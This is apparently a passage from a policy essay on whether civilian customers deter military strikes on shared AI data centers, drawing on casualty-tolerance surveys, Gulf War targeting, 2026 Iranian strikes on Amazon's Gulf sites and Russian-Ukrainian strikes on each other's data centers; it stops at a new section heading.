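Survey experiments can measure w among ordinary citizens, whose opinions may influence an elected government, by comparing people's answers to different versions of an imaginary strike. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes one by Allison, Herzog and Sukin, who varied the expected civilian casualties, the chance of success and the type of weapon. Americans preferred strikes with fewer civilian casualties even when they were less likely to work.

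In *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, Johns and Davies describe four experiments on representative samples in the United States and Britain. Higher death tolls lowered support for the use of force. According to Peace Science Digest, three of the experiments concerned air strikes and one a British ground intervention, and the researchers also varied details such as whether the report mentioned women and children.

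People who dislike civilian deaths may still approve an attack that causes them. A 2015 experiment by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a scenario in which the US military had found 20 Taliban leaders meeting in a building that also held 40 civilians, who knew nothing about the meeting. Respondents could choose to bomb the building and kill everyone, or let the leaders escape. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Public Opinion on Civilian Casualties in the War on Terror* reports that 66 percent approved the strike, accepting two civilian deaths for each Taliban leader, though support varied with the civilians' nationality.

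OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force* describes another experiment, in which the target was a chemical weapons facility in an Afghan village. Respondents could choose a small strike with a 45 percent chance of success and about 20 civilian deaths, or a larger strike with double the chance of success. The openDemocracy version of the article concludes from such surveys that most Americans weigh the ethics of war with a heavy bias toward American lives and security. If they saw a rival's AI project as a threat to their survival, that bias would presumably make them more willing to attack it.

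Survey answers also depend on what else respondents are told. Sagan and Valentino found that many Americans would support deliberately bombing an Iranian city to end a war, even if it killed up to two million civilians. The University of Massachusetts Amherst reports that Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery consider this finding highly misleading. According to a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the result on saturation bombing reversed when they repeated the experiment and mentioned the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect civilians in war. In a real crisis, lawyers and human rights groups would bring up the conventions, but they would have less opportunity if a government planned the strike in secret.

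The Taliban scenario comes closest to commingling, because the civilians share a building with a target they don't know about. But it doesn't show how people react when they think the enemy put the civilians there on purpose. They might blame the enemy for the deaths and so tolerate more of them. West reports that after Amiriyah, Arab countries in the American-led coalition did blame Saddam Hussein for using civilians as shields, while others called the strike an American massacre. A government that is seen using its own people as shields may therefore lose some of the sympathy it is counting on.

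All of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. It provides little information about how much weight leaders in Beijing, Moscow or Tehran would give to American deaths, and in discussions of MAIM the attacker is often China.

### Deaths and lost services

So far H has included only deaths, but an attack on a data center might cause few of them. Data centers employ few people for their size, and an attacker can strike at night. When a data center shares its servers or power supply with the public, the larger harm is likely to be the public's loss of services. An attacker may weigh that loss very differently from deaths.

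In the 1991 Gulf War, the Americans disabled Baghdad's electricity, water, transportation and communications while killing remarkably few people there for such a large city. By Arkin's count, they fired or dropped only 330 weapons on Baghdad over 43 days. Arkin quotes UNICEF, the UN children's fund, describing the city as a body with its skin intact and its main bones broken.

Some of that disruption was intentional. Air planners hoped that cutting off the regime's communications would cause unrest or even its overthrow. Davis says that cutting the electricity in winter forced people to burn oil for heat and cooking, which used up fuel and put more pressure on the government. The planners thus treated civilian deaths as a reason against a strike, but the loss of some services as a reason for it.

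By 2003 US forces had become more careful. A senior American official told Human Rights Watch that they attacked the equipment that distributes electricity in Iraq but left the power plants alone. A country can evidently change how much weight it gives to civilian services from one war to the next.

The protection that civilians give a shared data center depends almost entirely on how the attacker views civilian disruption. Suppose an attacker with the original numbers expects a strike to cause ten deaths and an outage affecting a million people. The deaths add only 0.5 to its costs. If it counts the outage as a cost of 25, the total is 65.5 and it holds off. If it doesn't care about the outage, the total is 40.5 and it strikes. If it counts the outage as a benefit worth 25, the total falls to 15.5 and striking is even more attractive.

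Some attackers want disruption. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 war, and Davis writes that the coalition feared the missiles' political effects more than their military ones. If Israel had responded by attacking Iraq, the coalition might have split. Hunting the missiles took about a tenth of the US Air Force's effort. An attacker with similar aims would prefer a data center that serves banks to one that runs only military models. The strikes on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine offer some evidence of whether attackers who want disruption are more common than those who don't.

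Cutting off services can also lead to deaths. Hundreds of civilians were in the Amiriyah bunker after four weeks in which ordinary homes had proved fairly safe. Davis thinks the most likely explanation is an intelligence officer's suggestion that well-connected families went there for electricity and hot water because the bombing had cut off the city's power. If so, the earlier strikes on the power supply helped put the victims in the bunker. An attacker that counts only the people near an explosion will miss such deaths and show less restraint than it should.

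### How a limited strike can lead to a wider war

An attacker has to think about R even if it cares nothing for civilians. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined a similar problem in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they rely on the same systems. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles but can also help defend against conventional ones. An enemy might attack the satellites so that its conventional missiles could get through, and the United States might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

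An attack on a mixed data center is similarly ambiguous. The attacker may want only to stop a training run, but the defender sees bank payments fail and government systems go down, perhaps along with some of its own military computing. In the first hours, the defender cannot reliably tell whether the attacker has finished. It may interpret the strike as the start of an attack on the whole society and respond accordingly. Delaney warns that an attack on AI infrastructure may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power.

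The comparison with nuclear forces holds only in part. A country that loses its early-warning satellites may fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to act at once. Losing a commercial data center creates much less of that pressure, unless the armed forces command their troops through it.

Mixing can deter even an attacker that doesn't care about civilian harm, if the attacker expects that harm to bring stronger retaliation. In the original example, an attacker with w = 0 would strike the city site because its expected costs are only 40. If it expects the civilian harm to double the retaliation from 30 to 60, its expected costs rise to 70 and it does not attack. But if it still expects 30, it will attack and then face twice the retaliation it planned for, so mixing will have failed to prevent the strike and helped turn it into a larger war.

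An attacker could make that mistake in several ways. *Against racing to AGI* describes a scenario in which a state wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced AI at a data center, fires missiles at it, and so risks nuclear escalation. Such an error is more likely when military and civilian work share the same clouds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that leaders in a crisis may have to decide quickly while handling huge amounts of AI-generated data.

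UNIDIR points out that a country's military computing can be located in neutral states, so an enemy that wants to cut it off may have to attack countries that are not in the war. For example, bombing the Israeli archive on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands would have been an attack on a NATO member.

A government can try to make attackers fear retaliation without endangering civilians, by announcing that it will respond severely to any attack on its AI projects, wherever they are. Delaney suggests this for those who would rather see the United States race ahead than accept MAIM. An enemy might find the threat less believable for a project in an empty desert than for one in a city, because a government whose citizens had just died would be under more pressure to retaliate.

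## The Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centers that served banks, shops and taxi apps. These strikes, and the ones that followed, are some of the best evidence on whether civilian customers deter attackers. This evidence is limited because the sites were ordinary cloud data centers rather than training campuses for frontier AI, and nobody has publicly shown that they did any military work.

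### The first strikes

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states, several of which host American forces. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was hit and caught fire. Amazon at first told customers only that "objects" had struck the building, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Murphy's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* puts the attack before dawn, but the 4:30 a.m. in Amazon's notice was US Pacific time, which is 12 hours behind the UAE.

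Iranian drones hit a second Amazon site in the UAE that day or the next, and another exploded near a third site, in Bahrain. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain data center or at something close to it.

Amazon reported structural damage, power disruptions and water damage from firefighting. One site lost 14 racks of servers, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls the damage moderate and the disruption extensive.

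Amazon's backup design helps explain the difference. It can cope with the loss of one availability zone, but the strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

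About 60 Amazon cloud services went down. Just Security notes that people in the UAE could not use some banking and food-delivery apps. The companies affected included the taxi and delivery platform Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the software provider Snowflake, according to SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights group. Amazon advised its customers to move their work out of the Middle East.

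### A long outage and permanent losses

The outage lasted far longer than the fires. Amazon said on April 30 that neither region could reliably support customers and that repairs would take several more months. It stopped billing customers there in the meantime. In Bahrain, a second zone had already failed in April and taken the whole region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

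On September 15, Amazon announced that it had permanently lost any data stored only in the Bahrain region, or only in the UAE zone that had caught fire on March 1. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, nearly a year after the first strike.

Most customers had moved elsewhere by then. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that these customers had restored backups or copied data that was still accessible. The customers who permanently lost data were therefore those with no copy outside the damaged sites. A military is more likely than a small company to keep copies of important files in another country, so a strike like this could easily do more lasting harm to civilian customers than to a military one.

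### Tehran and the target lists

On March 11 a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank. According to CSIS, it held salary data for Iran's regular army and for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the separate force that had attacked Amazon's data centers. The strike disrupted military pay and, at least temporarily, online banking. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the IRGC.

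The same day, Tasnim, a news agency close to the IRGC, published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The targets were six IBM sites, five each for Amazon and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and the data analysis company Palantir. Tasnim argued that the conflict was becoming an "infrastructure war" and that this widened Iran's range of legitimate targets. The timing suggests the list may have been partly a response to the bank strike. Iran later named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, including the Emirati AI company G42, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

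At the end of March the IRGC again threatened American technology companies, this time accusing them of helping to assassinate Iranian officials. IBTimes India's *Iran targets US-linked firms, hits Amazon Web Services data centre* reports that the IRGC advised the companies' employees to leave their workplaces. A day later, an Iranian strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company that hosts Amazon systems. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the link to Amazon.

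The IRGC claimed another attack on July 21, after an agreement between Iran and the United States had collapsed. It said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's data infrastructure in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain immediately commented, and Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) notes that the claim could not be independently verified.

| Date in 2026 | Reported target | Iran's stated reason | Confirmation |
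|---|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Two Amazon sites in the UAE, one in Bahrain | Amazon's support for the US military | Amazon confirmed damage at all three |
| April 1 | Batelco's headquarters in Bahrain | Retaliation for assassinations | Bahrain confirmed a fire at a company it didn't name |
| July 21 | Amazon's data center in Bahrain | Retaliation for US strikes on an unfinished nuclear plant | None at the time from Amazon or Bahrain |

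### Iran's reasons and the missing evidence of military work

In Iran's first explanation of the strikes, state television said the IRGC had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, as quoted by Just Security. The Intercept interprets the aim as highlighting that role, which makes more sense, since bombing a building is unlikely to reveal what its servers were doing.

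No public evidence shows that any military was using these sites, or that the strikes hindered anyone's operations. The American rule on storing government data domestically makes it unlikely that the sites held sensitive Pentagon files. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that Amazon keeps classified work, and unclassified work at the Pentagon's levels 4 and 5, in the United States. He said the damaged sites could have held contractors' data or other non-operational data. The armed forces of the UAE or Bahrain might also have been customers. Military use is still possible, since a model helping American forces in the region could have run there to save time.

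Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts more of the blame on Washington, arguing that the United States treated investment in Gulf data centers as a test of loyalty and then made them dual-use for its own military. Even if that is a fair account of American policy, it does not establish what was running in the buildings Iran hit, which matters for both the legality of the strikes and Iran's motive.

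Iran's later explanations had less to do with what the servers were doing. It presented the April and July attacks as retaliation for its enemies' actions elsewhere. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so a missile in July could have destroyed equipment or delayed repairs, but it could hardly have interrupted much computing, military or civilian.

Iran was retaliating against other infrastructure at the time. On July 18 it struck a Kuwaiti power and desalination plant, probably in response to an alleged American strike on an Iranian desalination plant the day before, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026). An American company's data center may therefore have been worth attacking simply because it was American and expensive.

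### Whether civilian customers made a difference

The data centers served civilian customers, but this did not prevent the March strikes. Amazon advertises its cloud to businesses, so Iran could have learned without spying that an attack might cut people off from their banks.

They might still have limited what came afterward. Iran published a list of 29 sites and seems to have attacked few of them. But it may have wanted its missiles for other targets, or expected Gulf air defenses to stop them. It may also have preferred to keep the remaining data centers under threat, since it couldn't bargain with a building it had already destroyed. The warning to employees is also ambiguous, because it could have been an attempt to avoid deaths or an easy way to empty American offices. At most it was meant to protect the people inside the buildings, and it did nothing for customers who needed the servers.

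Iran could also have ignored the civilians altogether. In terms of the inequality in the previous section, it had little to weigh against a strike. The drones were cheap, and the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, so it probably had less to fear from further retaliation than a country at peace would. Many of the people who lost services lived in Gulf states that Iran was attacking anyway, so even a small or doubtful military gain could have seemed worth it.

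There is better evidence that Iran targeted the data centers for their economic value. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN report, describes an Iranian strategy of responding to military force by inflicting economic damage. Iran had also fired at its neighbors' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. In October, *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, said further American attacks would put investments in data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables at risk.

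On November 30, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, made the threat more openly. He said Iran could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking American-linked data centers in the region if the United States ordered new strikes. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) also quotes his claim that no American family's wealth would escape the effects. He was threatening the data centers because of the economic damage an attack would do, regardless of what the servers were running.

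These statements came seven months or more after the first strikes, when Iran had already seen how much disruption a few drones could cause. They are good evidence of how Iran saw data centers by the autumn, but weaker evidence of its thinking on March 1. Rezaei was also trying to deter an American attack, which gave him a reason to exaggerate.

His threat concerned American investors more than people in the Gulf, and a data center can be valuable to investors without local customers. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, an AI campus near Abu Dhabi, as a potential target. The campus was still under construction, so Iran could not have chosen it for services it was already providing to civilians. Iran more likely chose it for its American partners, its $30 billion price, and its location near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. Keeping civilian customers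 out of such a campus would not make it much less attractive to an attacker who wanted to hurt American investors.

The Bank Sepah strike is closer to a test of commingling, because the data center held military payroll data and the attack also disrupted ordinary banking. The data center's civilian use didn't prevent the attack, but it isn't known how much civilian disruption the attackers expected, or whether they changed the timing or the weapon to reduce it.

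Neither case tests a deliberate shield, because there is no sign that anyone put military work in Amazon's Gulf data centers, or military payrolls in a bank's, in the hope that civilians would protect them. The public record also leaves out any strikes that a government considered and rejected because of civilian harm, so the presence of civilian customers may have saved a Gulf data center without the public knowing. And the choices of a country already under bombardment are a poor guide to how China, for example, would weigh a preventive strike on an American training campus in peacetime.

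### Investors and Gulf governments

Pure DC, a British data center operator, paused all its investments in the region after damage to one of its UAE facilities, SMEX reports. OpenAI was supposed to take a fifth of the capacity of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase. By mid-September 2026 it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The delay may have causes other than the war, since the parties announced the deal in May 2025, about nine months before the war began. OpenAI said it was making good progress with the UAE.

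Amazon says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and remains committed to customers in both countries. The strikes made the Gulf riskier but gave Amazon little reason to build less overall, because its worldwide plans are far larger than its likely losses there. Haranas puts Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion, mostly for new infrastructure.

Emily Harding, who wrote the CSIS commentary, wants the US government to take on part of that risk. She argues that the government should treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, share more intelligence with those companies, and perhaps act as a backup insurer for war damage. She doubts civilian status will protect the companies, because she thinks adversaries such as Iran and Russia are unlikely to care about it. Her first proposal would instead make attackers fear retaliation,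 regardless of where a data center is or who uses it.

The UAE had planned the 5-gigawatt project as a single campus of ten square miles, but Emirati officials began reviewing the plans soon after the first Iranian attacks. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed people, reports that the project will now probably become a network of data centers spread across the country.

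Officials are also considering building some of the data centers underground and adding drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster, will probably stay where it is, with some extra protection from air attack. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to final or how it would affect costs and schedules. G42, which leads the project and is controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, said work was proceeding as planned.

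The reported changes would make the computers harder to hit or make each hit less damaging. None of them relies on civilians to discourage an attack, though civilians will still depend on the project. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, one of the American partners, has said that the first phase will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. That could separate it from most civilian users, although the purpose seems to be to protect the data rather than the civilians.

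## The Russian and Ukrainian strikes on each other's data centers

In October 2026, after several weeks of Russian strikes on data centers in Kyiv, Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers that held AI supercomputers as well as servers for taxi rides, maps, payments and email. Two of these sites trained AI models and belonged to a cloud that much of the country uses every day. By contrast, nobody has shown that Amazon's Gulf sites trained AI models.

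### The Russian strikes on Kyiv

Russia has attacked Ukrainian data centers since the start of its full-scale invasion in 2022. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a Microsoft report that Ukrainian government data centers were among Russia's first cruise missile targets. Russia stepped up these attacks in mid-September 2026. According to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War thought the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after battlefield setbacks.

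On September 23, drones damaged several data centers and network sites in Kyiv. About 100,000 households in and around the city had trouble with their fixed-line internet, as Antoniuk reported in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (2026). One provider, Utels, restored service to most customers within about two hours. Another, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network. A third reported outages as far away as the Khmelnytskyi region in western Ukraine, after what it described as a strike on a central internet exchange. The attack also affected web hosting and court services, according to CircleID's *Russian Attack Disrupts Internet and Digital Services Across Kyiv*.

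More strikes followed almost daily. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two of them. On September 25 Russia damaged a Datagroup data center in a Kyiv office building, but Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day Russia hit a Cosmonova data center in another office building. Cosmonova had to shut it down, and several television channels went off the air.

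By October 12 Russia had damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers, and it continued its strikes after Ukraine began to retaliate. On October 19 a ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a Datagroup data center, and the company said it could not restore the site, according to NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

It is hard to say how many of the deaths in these attacks happened because of the data centers. The September 23 strikes killed two people in Kyiv, injured at least 43, and damaged homes, railway infrastructure and a historic market. An attack on the city's Solomianskyi district two days later killed at least three people and injured seven, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). On September 28 a drone set fire to a National Academy of Sciences building, killing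 one person and injuring three. An office of the telecommunications company Ukrtelecom is nearby, which may explain the attack.

### Five Ukrainian strikes in eleven days

Ukraine first attacked Yandex, a technology company often called Russia's Google, hitting three of its six Russian data centers in four days. It then attacked a data center and AI hub owned by Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and a data center serving VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. The timing comes from ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story.

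| Date in October 2026 | Site | AI equipment | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Two supercomputers | Fire and complete shutdown |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | None reported | Several sections disabled |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | One supercomputer | Complete shutdown |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | The bank's AI hub | Not disclosed |
| 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | None reported | Not disclosed |

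Ukraine may have struck again since then. Udinmwen (2026), in *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers*, counts strikes in six regions, one more than these five sites cover. Vetokhin (2026), in *Восстановление после атак*, mentions mass attacks on Russian data centers in October and November.

The three Yandex sites Ukraine hit have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). Kaluga accounts for 63 megawatts of that and is the largest data center in Russia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Part of Kaluga survived, so the strikes destroyed less than the full 115 megawatts.

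The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) estimates that the sites Ukraine hit in October had roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity. The newspaper links this figure to an article it published before the last two strikes, so the figure probably covers only the Yandex sites. If so, Russia's data centers have a total capacity of around 1,050 megawatts, about as much as Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

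Yandex had run drills for losing one of its six data centers, but not for losing three in four days. Amazon's backup design had failed in the UAE for much the same reason. An attacker who knows how many sites a company can lose and still operate can hit more than that number.

### What each side said

Russia said the Ukrainian data centers were doing military work. On September 26 its Defense Ministry said they "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces." It said the New-Telco and United DC sites in Kyiv supported Ukraine's defense ministry and security agencies. Antoniuk notes that nobody could independently verify this claim about the two sites. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports that Russia justified striking two more sites more broadly, saying they provided fast internet to Ukrainian troops.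 On September 30 the ministry said it had hit the De Novo data center because the center exchanged internet traffic for the armed forces, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026).

Some of this may well be true, since Ukraine moved intelligence and targeting data into cloud systems earlier in the war and its soldiers use the internet. But a large internet provider in a country at war almost certainly has some military users, so Russia's broader reason could apply to most of Ukraine's telecommunications industry.

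The ministry also posted a picture of a drone on social media with the words "Digital detox" and "Mandatory!" It said the drones had forced this detox on Ukrainian soldiers. Civilians lost their connections too. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the data centers critical civilian infrastructure and pointed out that civilians need the internet for warnings of incoming missiles and drones. A strike on a data center may contribute to deaths elsewhere in the city if a family misses a warning because its provider is down.

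President Volodymyr Zelensky instead described Ukraine's strikes as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, adding that Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers and "we responded." He did not say in that statement that Yandex was doing military work, which would be a very different legal justification from retaliation.

*Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the attacks as part of a wider campaign against the infrastructure of Russia's largest businesses. Ukraine had already caused a severe fuel shortage by hitting oil refineries, and had struck huge warehouses belonging to the online retailers Wildberries and Ozon. Ukraine must have known that millions of Russians use Yandex, and it had good reason to see their dependence as part of the company's value as a target, because an outage at a company nobody used would have done little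 damage to the Russian economy.

In terms of the earlier inequality, Ukraine may have counted lost civilian services as a benefit and civilian deaths as a harm. American planners seem to have made a similar distinction in Baghdad in 1991. Yandex said the Kaluga strike injured none of its employees, and neither Antoniuk nor the Associated Press reports any deaths in the attacks on Russian data centers. This could be because Ukraine took care to avoid casualties or because large data centers employ few people.

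Russia's strikes on Kyiv's data centers led Ukraine to retaliate against Russian data centers within about two weeks of the attack that cut off 100,000 households. Russia had either underestimated this risk or accepted it. The retaliation did not stop Russia, which destroyed the Datagroup site the day after the strike on VKontakte. Neither the threat to Russia's own data centers nor the presence of Ukrainian civilians kept Russia from attacking Ukraine's data centers.

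### Damage to Russian AI work

Early reports suggested that the strikes had badly damaged Russian AI. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society, an internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that they had set Russia "far behind in the AI race." Four days after that story, Yandex said all three supercomputers had survived. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that the company had moved them to more secure locations and would use them again to train language models.

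Yandex's claim is plausible, since a fire or a loss of power can close a large building without damaging every rack. But the company has reason to play down its losses. Its shares fell about 4% after the second strike, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). The supercomputers were still offline when Yandex made its announcement on October 26, so they had lost at least two weeks of work and probably more. Sberbank has said little about the damage at Balakovo, and the effect on its AI work could be worse.

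An attacker can close a data center with missiles fairly easily. But the chips are harder to replace than the building, especially in Russia, whose AI companies were already short of both chips and electricity. If the developer can move the chips and use them elsewhere, the attack only delays the AI project. People who had files on the data center's other servers may lose them permanently.

The pattern of attacks doesn't show whether Ukraine was targeting the supercomputers. Ukraine hit three of Yandex's six data centers, including both that held the supercomputers, but a random choice of three would include both one time in five. Ukraine also attacked Kaluga and St. Petersburg, where no AI supercomputer is known to have been. It may have chosen Kaluga for its size, and all five sites to damage Russian business.

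It is also uncertain how far Yandex's training counts as strategic AI work. President Vladimir Putin has put AI at the center of his plans for economic growth and wants Russia to have its own "sovereign" AI infrastructure. But no public evidence shows that the supercomputers trained anything for the armed forces. They were also small by the standards of frontier AI. The three Yandex sites together have about a ninth of New Carlisle's capacity, and the supercomputers used only part of the Yandex sites' capacity.

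Ukraine therefore had little reason to fear what these machines might produce. Like the Gulf strikes, the case is a better guide to wartime targeting than to preventive strikes. It suggests that a government at war may attack a shared site even when it would gain fairly little from stopping the AI work there.

### Small towns and a national outage

Sasovo is a town of fewer than 30,000 people, several hours' drive southeast of Moscow. The Vladimir site is in the suburbs of a much larger city. The two data centers had customers all over Russia, and people all over the country lost services.

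Users had trouble booking taxis, ordering food, reading email and paying through Yandex Pay. In some homes, Yandex's voice assistant and the devices it controls stopped working. The outages spread to more than a dozen services that rent Yandex's servers, including retailers, internet providers, an online psychotherapy service and the Russian part of TikTok. Some arbitration courts, which hear commercial disputes in Russia, reportedly canceled or postponed sessions and cut access to their databases.

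Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026. Yandex has not published how many of them were affected, though reports sometimes use the total as that number. Even a count of affected customers would leave out most of the harm, because a single customer might be a bank or a shop with millions of customers of its own.

Yandex arranged for three competitors to help its customers move their data and services. One was VK Cloud, which belongs to the same group as VKontakte, the last of Ukraine's five targets. Yandex also changed its terms of service so that it would not be liable for failures caused by drone strikes, which left customers with more of the cost.

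The company restored its main features by the end of October, but not all of its customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex Cloud recovered 97.16% and permanently lost the other 2.84%. Customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Ordinary users of Disk, Yandex's file storage service, could reach 99.99% of their files again by December 2, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

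Industry sources told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that replacing the equipment at the damaged Yandex data centers could take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). Most of the experts the Associated Press consulted expected repairs to take months, if not years. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that companies in the industry also expect higher prices for servers and cloud services, which may raise costs even for Russians who never used Yandex.

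The location of the data centers may have made more difference to deaths. Russia hit office buildings in central Kyiv, while Ukraine's first target was a large site in a small town. All the reported deaths were in Kyiv. The comparison is rough because Russia was attacking many other things in the city on the same nights, but it fits the idea that building data centers away from cities protects neighbors, though not distant customers. Even neighbors may still be at some risk. CEOBS warns that data centers are often in populated areas and that little is known about the pollution people are exposed to when one burns.

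### Copies at home and copies abroad

Ukraine has stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which the Associated Press says limited the damage from Russian attacks. Russia requires companies to keep data inside the country. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consulting firm Eurasia Group, argued that this made Russia's data easier to destroy, and that the country was too large for its air defenses to cover. The United States has a similar rule for government data, although American data centers would be much harder for its enemies to reach with drones.

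Russia's storage rule probably explains only part of its losses. The Yandex customers with automatic backups kept all their data, even though those copies were presumably in Russia too. Russia is also big enough to put copies thousands of kilometers from Ukraine. The more immediate problem was that half of Yandex's data centers were within range of Ukrainian drones and had too little protection.

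Copies also don't help much without spare computers to run them on. Russian companies were already using nearly 90% of the country's available cloud capacity, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026). UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reports in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* that some are now looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. It is unclear how they would use these sites and still comply with the storage rule.

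Ukraine could move its records abroad, but much of the network that connects its people has to stay in the country. A household in Kyiv can't use a copy stored in Poland if its internet provider has lost its equipment, and a television channel needs a working connection as well as its recordings.

An ally's territory offers protection that local civilians do not, because a Russian missile strike on a data center in a NATO country might start a new war, while a strike on one in Kyiv would not.

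Sabotage is a cheaper way around that obstacle. CEOBS mentions an attempted arson at a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, on October 18 and claims that Russia commissioned it. The target was probably equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service, rather than stored data. In September, a fire damaged a Starlink ground station in Poland that helps connect Ukraine to the internet. Polish authorities suspected sabotage but had not established a Russian role. A country that hosts equipment for a state at war may expose its own people to some of the risk.

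### More mixing after the strikes

Putin responded by ordering commercial data centers to reserve capacity for the state's computer systems, and a new government commission can demand access to it within 24 hours, as Hyatt reported in *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity* (2026). The purpose seems practical, since the government needs somewhere to run its systems when a data center burns down. But a site that now serves only civilians could start doing state work without its customers or Ukrainian planners knowing, which could make Ukraine more suspicious of every large Russian data center.

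To protect its data, Yandex has opened cloud sites at undisclosed locations and turned on backups by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Maksut Shadayev, who heads Russia's digital development ministry, said it was working out with the Defense Ministry how to defend the existing sites. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said his government was protecting communications sites directly and looking for "unconventional solutions," while planning for the worst case.

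## When a shared data center becomes a lawful target

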